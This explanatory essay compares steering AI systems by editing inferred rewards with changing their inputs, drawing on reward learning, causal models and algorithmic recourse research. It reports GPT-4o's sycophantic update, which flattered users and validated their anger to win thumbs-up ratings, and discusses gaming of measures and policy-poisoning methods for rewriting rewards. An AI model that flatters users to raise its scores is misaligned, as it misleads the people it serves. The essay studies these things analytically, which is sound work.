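# Steering an AI system by editing its inferred objective versus intervening on its inputs

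## Objectives, inputs and the two ways of changing what a system does

What an AI system does depends on the objective its designers built or trained it to serve and on what it receives while it runs (instructions, observations, surroundings). People who want different behavior can change either one. An *objective edit* is a deliberate change to the objective attributed to a system. An *input intervention* changes what the system receives and leaves its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its reward alone. Often nobody outside the developer can read the objective, and sometimes nobody has written one down, so researchers have devised methods for reconstructing it from behavior. They can then calculate how the objective would have to differ for the system to behave as wanted. The result is a counterfactual, a statement of how things would have turned out had something been different,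 and acting on it may not produce the behavior it describes.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to choose between the two approaches in an unusually harmless case. Its language models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors with GPT-5.1, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced the habit to a reward, a numerical score that training uses to make some outputs more likely than others. The company had designed this reward to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

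OpenAI then used both approaches. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to that model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduced the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for queries that call for them.

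A more serious episode a year earlier shows why operators often change the prompt first. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the main reward that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to limit the damage, and the next day began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours.

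Neither episode isolates the effect of changing a reward. In the goblin case, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, so nobody can tell how much the reward alone contributed. The effect of the inputs is also unclear. Retiring the personality lowered goblin mentions in one version of GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

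### States, actions, policy and return

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, supplies the vocabulary for stating the problem exactly. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step *t* the system is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ, which leads to a new state sₜ₊₁ with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state. A *reward function* R gives each such step a number. The *return* is the sum of these numbers along a whole run, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected return of a policy as

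J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

where E stands for the average over the runs that the policy might produce. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. An optimal policy makes J as large as possible.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and finding it earns a reward of 1. Going right therefore has an expected reward of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left has an expected reward of 0.30.

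Suppose somebody wants the mouse to go left. One way is to change the reward so that the mouse loses a point for finding the cheese. Going right is then worth −0.70 and going left −0.30, so a mouse that maximizes reward goes left. The other way is to put the cheese on the left nine times in ten and let the mouse learn this. Both changes produce the same behavior at first, but once somebody moves the cheese back, the mouse with the old reward goes right again, while the mouse with the new reward still goes left.

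*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the same scheme to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. The user's prompt is the initial state. The reward is missing because ordinary writing has no equivalent of winning a game, so developers have to construct one from data. In this scheme, a new prompt changes the model's state but not its policy. Changing the reward has no effect on the state, and it affects the policy only if some process updates the policy in response.

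### Three things called an objective

Whether such a process exists depends on which of three things the word "objective" refers to.

Some systems use a reward to make decisions while they run, so an edit to the objective takes effect at the next decision. For example, a route planner that minimizes travel time scores possible routes and picks the fastest. If its owner changes the scoring rule to minimize tolls instead, its next route will be the one with the lowest tolls.

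In most trained neural networks, the reward shapes the weights during training, and only the weights remain afterwards. OpenAI explains that during reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. Kenton and colleagues compare the trained policy to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat does not adapt, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. A trained policy is generally frozen in the same way. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently, so the training process counts as an agent but the finished policy usually does not.

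The frozen policy, if it pursues anything, need not pursue the reward that shaped it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and that these need not include any representation of reward. If training gives a reward exactly when the agent reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. The argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earns without building a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, points to a rebuttal by the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Even if gwern is right about a particular system, changing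 the reward won't change its frozen weights until training runs again. Telling the system about the change might change what it does, but that would be an input intervention.

Retraining can also give a reward wider effects than its designers intended. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. As mentions of goblins became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion in answers written without the prompt.

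The remaining kind of objective is the *inferred reward*, which an observer reconstructs to explain the behavior they see. It exists in the observer's notes or computer. OpenAI could inspect the reward it had used, but an outsider who had only ChatGPT's answers might have fitted a reward function with a positive term for goblins, and that function could have predicted the answers quite well. Deleting the term would have changed the outsider's predictions but not ChatGPT's answers. To change the system, someone has to act on the edited reward by loading it into a planner, training the system on it, altering the network's internal workings to imitate its effect, or using it as a hint about what to put in the prompt.

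### Inferring a reward from behavior

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that would account for a given policy or a record of its actions. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for a good policy. IRL also differs from plain imitation, which copies the actions without inferring their purpose.

To reason backwards from actions to rewards, the observer needs an assumption about how rewards produce actions. Skalse and Abate call this the behavioral model, and find three in common use. The simplest takes the observed policy to be optimal. Another, maximum causal entropy, supposes that the policy maximizes return plus a bonus for randomness. The third, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

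P(a in state s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action *a* and acting optimally afterwards, the sum runs over all available actions *a′*, and β sets how sharply the policy favors better actions.

If the mouse goes right 88 times in 100, the odds of 88 to 12 have a natural logarithm of about 2, which under this model equals β times the difference in value between right and left. An observer who knows the odds for ice and cheese, and assumes that β is 5, gets a difference of 0.4 and concludes that cheese is worth 1 to the mouse. If the observer assumed that β was 1, the same record would imply that cheese is worth 5, so several rewards can fit one policy. The inference also depends on what the mouse believes. If the mouse were misinformed about the cheese and went left, an observer who assumed that it knew the truth would conclude that it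 disliked cheese. The natural edit to its objective would then be to make it like cheese more, although it only needed better information.

How accurate an inferred reward must be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate point out that for imitation, it hardly matters whether the reward matches the demonstrator's real preferences as long as it helps the imitator, but for understanding an agent, the match is essential. Steering requires a way to change what drives the system, which even an accurate description may not provide.

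Observers often have comparisons to work from instead of sequences of actions: a person, or a system, sees two outputs and picks one. The usual tool is the *Bradley-Terry model* of 1952, which gives each output a score and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(R(A) − R(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. With two options and β at 1, Boltzmann rationality reduces to the same formula. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction.

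Developers use the formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method whose origins Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to economics, philosophy and optimal control. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A network called a *reward model* gives each response a score, and training adjusts the network so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones, by margins that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from a reference model, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes. The same paper notes that the formula can express only transitive preferences. If raters tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, giving each response a single score cannot reproduce their choices.

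A reward model fitted in this way describes the people who made the comparisons. The same equation fitted to an AI system's choices gives an inferred reward for that system. The two are easy to confuse because the mathematics is identical, but developers train systems on the first, while observers only calculate the second.

### Observing a value and setting it

The difference between describing a system and changing it has an exact form in the theory of causation. A *structural causal model*, as *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) defines it, consists of observed variables, background variables with a probability distribution, and one function for each observed variable that fixes its value from its direct causes and its own background variable:

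Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left, and not the other way round. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Intervening on a variable X, written do(X = x), replaces its function with the constant x. This removes every arrow into X and leaves the other functions unchanged.

*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) proves that intervening differs from observing, using a simple example. A hidden coin U lands on 1 or 0, and both X and Y copy it. Observing that X is 1 therefore shows that Y is also 1, but setting X to 1 reveals nothing about the coin and doesn't change how often Y is 1.

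ChatGPT's mentions of goblins are a practical example. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. This is an observation rather than an intervention, because users chose the personality themselves, and people who choose it might also ask more about fantasy games. OpenAI got nearer to an intervention when it compared samples from training with and without the Nerdy prompt, because the company decided which samples received it.

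In such a graph, the system's behavior causes the observer's estimate of its reward, so the arrow runs from behavior to inferred reward. Setting the inferred reward to a new value cuts that arrow, and no arrow leads from the inferred reward back to the system. The intervention therefore does not change the system's behavior, even if the estimate is excellent, just as moving the needle of an accurate thermometer does not warm the room.

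*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) represents an agent's stable preferences and its beliefs as separate variables. Preferences give rise to a desire, desire and beliefs together determine a goal, and the goal determines the agent's path. A network learns to recover the preferences and beliefs from the path, and an observer can then alter either one and compute what goal would follow. Keeping the two separate distinguishes a mouse that dislikes cheese from one that looks for it in the wrong place. However, the network learned its variables from a simulator that supplied the true mental states. The altered prediction also follows by construction from the assumed graph, and computing it has not changed any agent's path.

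The effect of an intervention that reaches the system also depends on when it is made. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before a policy is chosen, to which the agent can adapt, from those made afterwards, to which it cannot. If somebody moves the cheese and lets the mouse learn over many trials, the mouse changes direction, but if they move it for a single trial without the mouse's knowledge, the mouse goes right as usual and mostly finds nothing. Similarly, correcting a reward before training can shape the policy, but correcting it afterwards has no effect on behaviour unless the system plans from the reward or trains again.

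### From an inferred reward to changed behavior

An observer watches a system that follows a policy π and, using a behavioral model *f* that turns rewards into policies, infers a reward R for which *f*(R) matches what π does. The observer then calculates a different reward R′ for which *f*(R′) does what somebody wants. Neither step changes the system. Someone then acts on the calculation by replanning, retraining, altering the network or changing the system's inputs, and the system now follows some policy π′, which may not resemble *f*(R′).

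Researchers in *algorithmic recourse*, who study how people can reverse an unfavorable automated decision, have found the same gap between a correct counterfactual and an action that works. The test of an objective edit is whether, after an observer infers R and calculates R′ and someone acts on R′, the system behaves as predicted from R′, both in the situations the edit was for and in all others. An input intervention chosen without an inferred reward faces a similar test, because whoever rewrites a prompt also predicts what the system will do with it.

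## What algorithmic recourse found about acting on counterfactuals

Banks, employers and courts use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, separate two questions a rejected applicant might ask: why the model rejected them, and what they can do to change its decision. Explaining the rejection requires knowing only how the model turns inputs into decisions, because a profile the model would have accepted shows the applicant what was missing. Advising the applicant also requires knowing how the inputs affect one another in the world. Many early methods didn't account for these effects and simply offered the difference between an accepted profile and the applicant's own as advice.

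### The nearest counterfactual

Write x for the applicant's actual features and h for the decision rule. In the form that Sandra Wachter and colleagues gave the problem in 2017, a computer searches for the most similar profile x′ that gets a different decision:

minimize dist(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ plausible

A plausible profile is one that a real person might have, for instance because the data contain many people like it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, contrast this with a version that Berk Ustun and colleagues published in 2019, which searches for a change δ instead of a profile:

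minimize cost(δ; x) subject to h(x + δ) ≠ h(x), x + δ plausible and δ feasible

The cost term represents the applicant's effort, and the feasibility condition rules out advice to become younger or change gender. This version recommends actions, but it still predicts the outcome by adding δ to the applicant's features. That works only if each feature can change without affecting the others, or if the applicant can hold the others fixed without effort.

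Karimi and colleagues show how acting on a counterfactual can go wrong, using the example of a bank that lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000, so the bank refuses. In two nearby counterfactuals, the applicant qualifies with a salary of $100,000 (a 33% raise) or a balance of $30,000 (20% more savings). But if people save 30% of their salary, each extra dollar of salary also adds 30 cents to the balance, which the rule multiplies by five. Each extra dollar of salary therefore adds $2.50 to the score, and a raise of $10,000, to $85,000, is enough. An applicant who followed the salary counterfactual literally would seek a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

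In their other example, a farming team uses a model that predicts the yield of a rice paddy from temperature, sunlight, water and other factors. The team's main choice is where to put the paddy. The counterfactual recommendation is to move it to higher ground. But if the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 meters of elevation, moving the paddy uphill also cools it, and the predicted yield may not change.

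### What makes a counterfactual safe to act on

Suppose that someone changes only the variables that differ in the nearest counterfactual, and sets them to their counterfactual values. According to Karimi and colleagues' Proposition 3.1, this person will in general end up with the counterfactual profile, and so be certain of the new decision, if and only if those variables don't affect any of the remaining features, directly or through other variables.

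The proof follows from how structural causal models work. A feature that is not downstream of the change keeps its old value, because nothing it depends on has moved. If no feature is downstream, the result is exactly x + δ. If there is one, its equation receives a new input and in general returns a new value, so the person arrives at a different profile. (The proof sets aside equations that happen to be flat around the change.)

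Acting on a counterfactual can succeed even when the outcome differs from the one calculated. In the loan example, nothing depends on the balance, so raising it to $30,000 works as calculated. But the balance depends on salary, so an applicant who got the full raise to $100,000 would end up with a balance of $32,500 and a score of $262,500, far above what the bank requires. Side effects help this applicant but hurt the rice farmers, and the counterfactual alone doesn't show which will happen.

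Holding every descendant fixed would restore the guarantee. The farmers could do this by building a climate-controlled greenhouse, and the applicant could do it by taking the raise and saving none of it. But the cost function leaves out the effort these measures take, and the applicant would be working to cancel an effect in their favor.

Karimi and colleagues propose searching over actions instead of profiles, an approach they call recourse through minimal interventions:

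minimize cost(A; x) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x), x_A plausible and A feasible

Here A is a set of interventions, and x_A is the profile that results from A and its effects. Calculating x_A takes three steps. The first recovers the background variables from the applicant's actual features. A balance of $25,000 on a salary of $75,000 is $2,500 more than the 30% rule predicts, so this applicant has $2,500 from other sources. The second step replaces the equation for salary with the constant $85,000. The third runs the remaining equations forward, which gives a balance of 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000 and a score of exactly $225,000.

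If advice taken from a counterfactual works at all, the minimal intervention takes no more effort, and often takes less. Researchers tested this on German Credit, a standard set of loan records. For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. The minimal intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months, and it took 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected people, counterfactual advice took on average 39% more effort than the minimal intervention when the decision rule was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The researchers calculated these efforts in a causal model that they assumed and fitted themselves, and no borrower carried out the advice.

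The main weakness of the approach is that it depends on a causal model. Karimi and colleagues point out in their survey that observational data alone cannot identify either the causal graph or its equations. The older methods do not avoid this problem, because they treat features as independent, which is also a causal assumption and usually a false one.

Setting a variable to a constant cuts it off from its usual causes, but many real actions only add to those causes. An applicant who borrows from family still saves from salary, and a doctor who gives insulin to a patient with diabetes cannot switch off the mechanisms that already regulate the patient's insulin level. Karimi and colleagues give a separate formula for such additive interventions. Anyone planning an action must first decide which kind it is.

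### Whether anyone can carry it out

When features affect each other, some can change even though a person cannot change them directly. For example, nobody can simply set their own credit score, but it changes when they pay off debts. Karimi and colleagues therefore distinguish features that cannot change, such as race, from those that change only as a result of other changes, such as a credit score, and those that a person can act on directly, such as a bank balance.

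Applicants also differ in which features they can change. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, using simulated loan data with seven features, four of which (income, savings, loan duration and loan amount) can in principle be changed. They gave a search procedure the true causal equations and required every recommended profile to be at least as probable as the applicant's own. The procedure found working advice for 95.9% of applicants when all four features were available. That share fell to 79.6% with three features, chosen at random for each person, 53.9% with two, and 22% with one.

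A faster neural method in the same study succeeded much more often, giving advice that changed the decision for 83.6% of applicants who could change only one feature. But it favored plausible profiles without requiring them, and only 25.8% of the profiles it aimed for were at least as probable as the applicant's own. Most of its advice therefore relied on unlikely profiles, for which the decision model's predictions are also less reliable.

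### Small errors, new models and imperfect execution

Even feasible advice based on the right causal model can fail, because the action that takes the least effort only just reaches the approval threshold. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, prove that such advice is fragile under three mild conditions: larger changes take strictly more effort, any feasible change is also feasible to a lesser degree, and background causes enter the causal equations as added terms. For any margin of error, however small, someone within that margin of the applicant would be refused after following the same advice. In the loan example, the applicant who earns $85,000 scores exactly the required $225,000, so a balance one dollar lower than expected would lead to a refusal.

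The researchers then calculated the advice that would take the least effort to follow on five datasets about lending, income and reoffending, and looked for the smallest disturbance that would make it fail. Disturbances between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were enough.

When the decision rule and the causal equations are linear, protecting advice against such errors is equivalent to calculating ordinary advice for a stricter rule. An applicant who aims for a salary of $86,000 instead of $85,000 ends up with a balance of $28,300 and a score of $227,500, which leaves room for a $500 shortfall in savings. Robust advice always requires more change than the minimum in this setting, and sometimes no robust advice exists. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to shift some of the burden to the decision-maker by training models to rely more on features that people can change.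 More people could then get robust advice. Accuracy did not fall on three of the five datasets and fell by up to 3% on the others.

The decision rule may change while the applicant is still saving. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) examined models that their owners retrain on newer data, data from another place or corrected data, and found that each kind of update can invalidate advice calculated for the old model. It also proved a lower bound on the probability of invalidation, and a trade-off between that probability and the effort the advice requires. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites earlier evidence that advice can fail even without new data, when a developer retrains the same model from different starting weights or leaves out a single data point. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe a related problem, in which advice calculated for one model may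 fail under another that is equally accurate. Advice survives such a switch more often if it places the applicant in a region with plenty of data, but reaching that region may take unnecessary effort.

A common remedy is to consider a range of possible future models and choose the advice that does best in the worst case. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced one such method, ROAR, and tested it on lending and education data. These methods protect only against the models included in the range.

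People also carry out advice imprecisely, and the errors add up over several steps. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) simulated this on German Credit, Adult (census records used to predict income) and COMPAS (records used to predict reoffending). It split each recommendation into small steps and added realistic noise to every step. The table gives the share of attempts that ended in a refusal, with the length of the recommended change (the sum of the changes to the rescaled features) in brackets.

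| Method | German Credit | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual (Wachter) | 75% (0.46) | 68% (0.29) | 67% (0.19) |
| FASTAR, plans steps but ignores noise | 51% (0.43) | 51% (0.09) | 5% (0.03) |
| PROBE, allows for noise added once | 70% (1.38) | 47% (12.24) | 65% (0.53) |
| ROSE, allows for noise at every step | 23% (0.54) | 4% (0.22) | 1% (0.04) |

PROBE gets its safety margin by recommending longer changes, but longer changes accumulate more noise, which removes most of the protection. ROSE, the paper's own method, has the lowest failure rates here, but its changes are longer than FASTAR's on all three datasets. On German Credit, it also found advice for only 71% of applicants, compared with 93% for FASTAR. A method can therefore look more robust partly because it gives no advice in the hard cases.

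### When several causal models fit the data

The most recent of these studies, *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott et al., 2026), deals with doubt about the causal graph. It describes a mortgage applicant whose savings and debt are correlated, but the data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each explanation fails under the other, while a slightly harder one that sets both savings and debt works under both.

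A larger simulation compared two methods of advising 1,000 rejected applicants, using chains of 20 variables for which 20 different graphs fit the data equally well. The strict method accepted only actions that worked under every graph. It made 341 recommendations, and 251 of them succeeded in the simulated world. The relaxed method accepted actions that worked under 80% of the graphs. It made 436 recommendations, but only 184 succeeded. For applicants who got advice from both methods, the relaxed advice required about a quarter less effort.

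Before consulting the simulator, the authors rechecked each recommendation on fresh samples from the fitted causal models, and all 436 relaxed recommendations passed. Agreement with the models used to calculate an action is therefore weak evidence that the action works, even when the check uses new random samples.

Requiring success under every graph can also leave nothing to recommend. In a case that Li and colleagues constructed to show this, all 100 applicants got advice with up to 15 candidate graphs. With 16 graphs, 95 did, with 18 only 38 did, and with the full set of 20 none did, even though every applicant had an action that would have worked under the true graph. Giving some graphs more weight helps if the weights favor the true graph. In a separate test on 500 applicants, the researchers deliberately put most of the weight on a wrong but optimistic graph. Recommendations rose from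 205 to 258, but successes fell from 162 to 38.

### Changing the decision and changing what it measures

So far, advice has counted as successful if the decision changes. But a bank's model predicts whether people will repay, and an action can change the prediction without making repayment more likely. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of a car insurer. Defensive drivers have fewer accidents and tend to buy minivans. The insurer cannot observe how defensively someone drives, so its model predicts a lower risk for minivan owners. A reckless driver who buys a minivan gets this lower prediction but still drives recklessly.

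Researchers call an action *gaming* if it changes the prediction but not the target, and *improvement* if it changes both. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) describes the difference in causal terms. In the standard account of gaming, none of the features people manipulate causes the target. These features may be effects of the target or share a cause with it, so they predict it well until people manipulate them.

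Gaming a model also becomes less effective as more people do it. If many reckless drivers buy minivans, minivans stop indicating careful driving, and an insurer that refits its model on the new data will no longer reward people for buying one. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes this as a moving goalpost, because the model loses accuracy, its owner redesigns it, and advice based on the old version no longer works.

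There are two main ways to respond. One is to leave the model alone and limit the advice to actions on causes of the target. König and colleagues do this because redesigning a model to encourage improvement can make it less accurate, since it has to give up useful signals such as the minivan. They add that somebody who wants to challenge a decision should still get a full account of the model, including the parts people could game. The other way is to change the model too. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) use causal knowledge to design decision systems that predict accurately both before and after people act on the advice, so that people who really improve also get accepted. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* chooses the model and the advice together, and reports less incentive to game and better predictions.

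These two results conflict less than they seem to, because a signal that people can fake is accurate only until they fake it. A model without that signal may lose accuracy on old data and gain accuracy on data collected after people act on its advice. All of these methods require knowing what causes the target, which is harder to establish than what predicts it. Even applicants who really improve may not get a loan if the bank has a fixed number to give, because it can raise its threshold as applicants improve.

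### Three tests for an objective edit

An observer who edits an inferred reward is in a similar position to someone who calculates an accepted profile. Starting from the inferred reward R and relying on the behavioral model *f*, the observer looks for the smallest change that gives the wanted behavior:

minimize dist(R, R′) subject to *f*(R′) behaving as wanted

Nothing in this problem refers to the system or to anything that a person could do to it. The counterpart of a minimal intervention would be to search over actions A and predict the policy π_A that the system follows after each:

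minimize cost(A) subject to π_A behaving as wanted and A feasible

The table sets out the correspondence, with input interventions alongside.

| | Recourse | Objective edit | Input intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the calculation changes | The applicant's features | The inferred reward | The prompt, observations or surroundings |
| What turns this into an outcome | The bank's decision rule | The observer's behavioral model | The system itself |
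| What someone then does | Earns or saves more | Replans, retrains, alters the network or writes an instruction | Supplies the new input |

An objective edit has *causal validity* if carrying it out produces the predicted behavior. Checking this means comparing what the system does after the action with *f*(R′), including in situations the edit was not meant to affect. For example, goblins also became more common in answers without the Nerdy prompt. Rerunning the observer's own model cannot replace this comparison, as the 436 relaxed recommendations showed.

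The prediction must also be about the result people care about. Flattery that earned GPT-4o a thumbs-up was like the reckless driver's minivan, because it raised the measure without improving the answer.

An edit is *feasible* if some available action brings about the recommended change. OpenAI could correct the Nerdy reward for later training, but not in time for GPT-5.5. For an OpenAI customer, a model's dispositions are like a credit score in that they change when the developer retrains the model, but the customer cannot set them. One can also calculate a reward R′ whose behavior no available training method would produce, just as the neural method in Budde and colleagues' study produced target profiles that few people have.

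*Robustness* means that the result holds despite errors in the estimate, imperfect execution, and later changes to the system or its surroundings. The mouse on the icy floor shows why a minimal edit is risky. An observer has inferred that cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and wants it to go left, away from where the cheese usually is. An optimal mouse turns left as soon as cheese is worth less than zero, so the observer recommends lowering the value by 1.01, to −0.01. If cheese was actually worth 1.05, the same reduction leaves it at 0.04 and the mouse still goes right. If the estimate was correct but the mouse chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 5, it goes left only 50.5% of the time. Lowering the value to −1 raises this to 88%, but the mouse then avoids cheese wherever it finds it.

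Several rewards may also fit the same behavior, just as several graphs fit the mortgage applicant's data. An observer could look for an edit that works for all of the rewards, but such an edit may be hard to make or may not exist.

### Where the analogy fails

The correspondence between recourse and objective edits is only an analogy. A salary is a fact about the applicant that the bank's rule takes as an input, whereas an inferred reward is only the observer's estimate. The bank's rule is also real and, in the examples above, known exactly, so anyone who reaches the accepted profile before the rule changes gets the loan. The observer only assumes *f*. Even if someone did train a system to have the reward R′, it could behave differently from *f*(R′), because *f* might be the wrong account of how that system chooses.

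Recourse usually holds the decision rule fixed while the applicant changes. Retraining changes the rule, which can upset an applicant's plans, but it is also how an AI system's objective is edited. The measured failure rates of recourse methods therefore don't estimate how often objective edits fail. Proposition 3.1 doesn't apply as a theorem either, because the terms of an inferred reward need not form a causal graph in which one term affects another. Its reasoning is still relevant, since the effect of an action includes everything the action changes. A calculation that changes one quantity and holds the others fixed doesn't describe an action that changes several.

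The analogy is most favorable for a planner that reads its reward at every decision. The planner's own search takes the place of *f*, so the outcome has fewer ways to differ from the calculation. For a trained network, retraining comes between the calculation and the outcome, and the outcome depends on the data, the algorithm and the initial weights.

Input interventions are a more literal case of recourse. The system stays fixed, and after an input produces an unwanted output, somebody looks for a nearby input that produces a better one. This requires no inferred reward, and people can try the candidate input on the system itself instead of on a model of it. The same tests apply. In a system that acts over many steps, a new instruction changes the first action, which changes what the system observes next, so an input can have descendants just as a salary does. Feasibility depends on who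 controls each input. A company that deploys a chatbot writes its system prompt but not its users' messages. A prompt tuned to one version of a model may stop working after an update, like advice based on a bank's old model.

An instruction is also more like the insulin injection than like setting a variable to a constant, because it adds to what training put into the weights. Even if OpenAI's instruction stopped Codex from ever mentioning goblins, GPT-5.5 would have the same tendency to mention them without the instruction.

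## Calculating a change to an inferred reward

A robot at a garden gate can reach its goal by crossing a flower bed, which takes one step, or by walking round it, which takes three. It can also stay put, which is worth 0. The robot crosses the bed, but its owner wants it to go round.

Suppose an observer has inferred that reaching the goal gives the robot a reward of 10 and that each step subtracts 1. Crossing is then worth 9 and going round 7, so any penalty above 2 for stepping on flowers should send the robot round. But the robot would also cross if each step actually subtracted 4, because crossing would be worth 6 and going round −2. The table shows what four edits do in each case, giving the values of crossing, going round and staying put, in that order.

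| Edit | If a step costs 1 | If a step costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 7, 0: crosses | 6, −2, 0: crosses |
| Flower penalty of 3 | 6, 7, 0: goes round | 3, −2, 0: crosses |
| Flower penalty of 9 | 0, 7, 0: goes round | −3, −2, 0: stays put |
| Goal worth 20, flower penalty of 9 | 10, 17, 0: goes round | 7, 8, 0: goes round |

If each step reduces the reward by 4, no flower penalty will make the robot go around the flowers, because the penalty only makes crossing them worse, and the long way is already worse than staying put. Combining the penalty with a higher value for the goal works in both cases, but it is a much larger edit than the penalty of 3 calculated from the observer's estimate.

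### The smallest edit with a margin

In the loan examples, a counterfactual changes the applicant's features. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this definition doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where an agent makes a sequence of decisions that depend on its goals and plans as well as on its current input. One can instead ask how the goal would have to differ. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, solve a general version of this problem. Write R for the inferred reward, R′ for the edited reward and w(s) for the action that somebody wants in state s. The problem is then to

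minimize ‖R′ − R‖ subject to Q′(s, w(s)) ≥ Q′(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

where the vertical bars measure the size of the change and ε is a margin greater than zero. Q′(s, a) is the expected return, under the edited reward, from taking action *a* and then behaving as wanted:

Q′(s, a) = R′(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q′(s′, w(s′))

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Without the margin, the wanted action could tie with another, and the system might choose either.

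The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck at one that is only better than its neighbors. An optimal agent's expected return normally involves a maximum over its next actions, which would make the equations nonlinear. But the constraints already force the wanted action to be the best one, so the value of w(s′) can replace the maximum. If the observer knows P, the constraints are then linear in R′ and Q′. The average of two edited rewards that satisfy them therefore satisfies them too, and the usual measures of size have no false minima over such a set. If P were also unknown, the equations would multiply one unknown by another, and this argument would fail.

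Ma and colleagues also prove that a solution always exists if the editor can set the reward of every action in every state separately. Their proof constructs one by giving the wanted action a Q-value of ε in every state and all other actions a Q-value of 0. Solving the equation for the reward then gives (1 − γ)ε for wanted actions and −γε for all others. This solution discards the original reward, so it is usually far from the smallest possible change.

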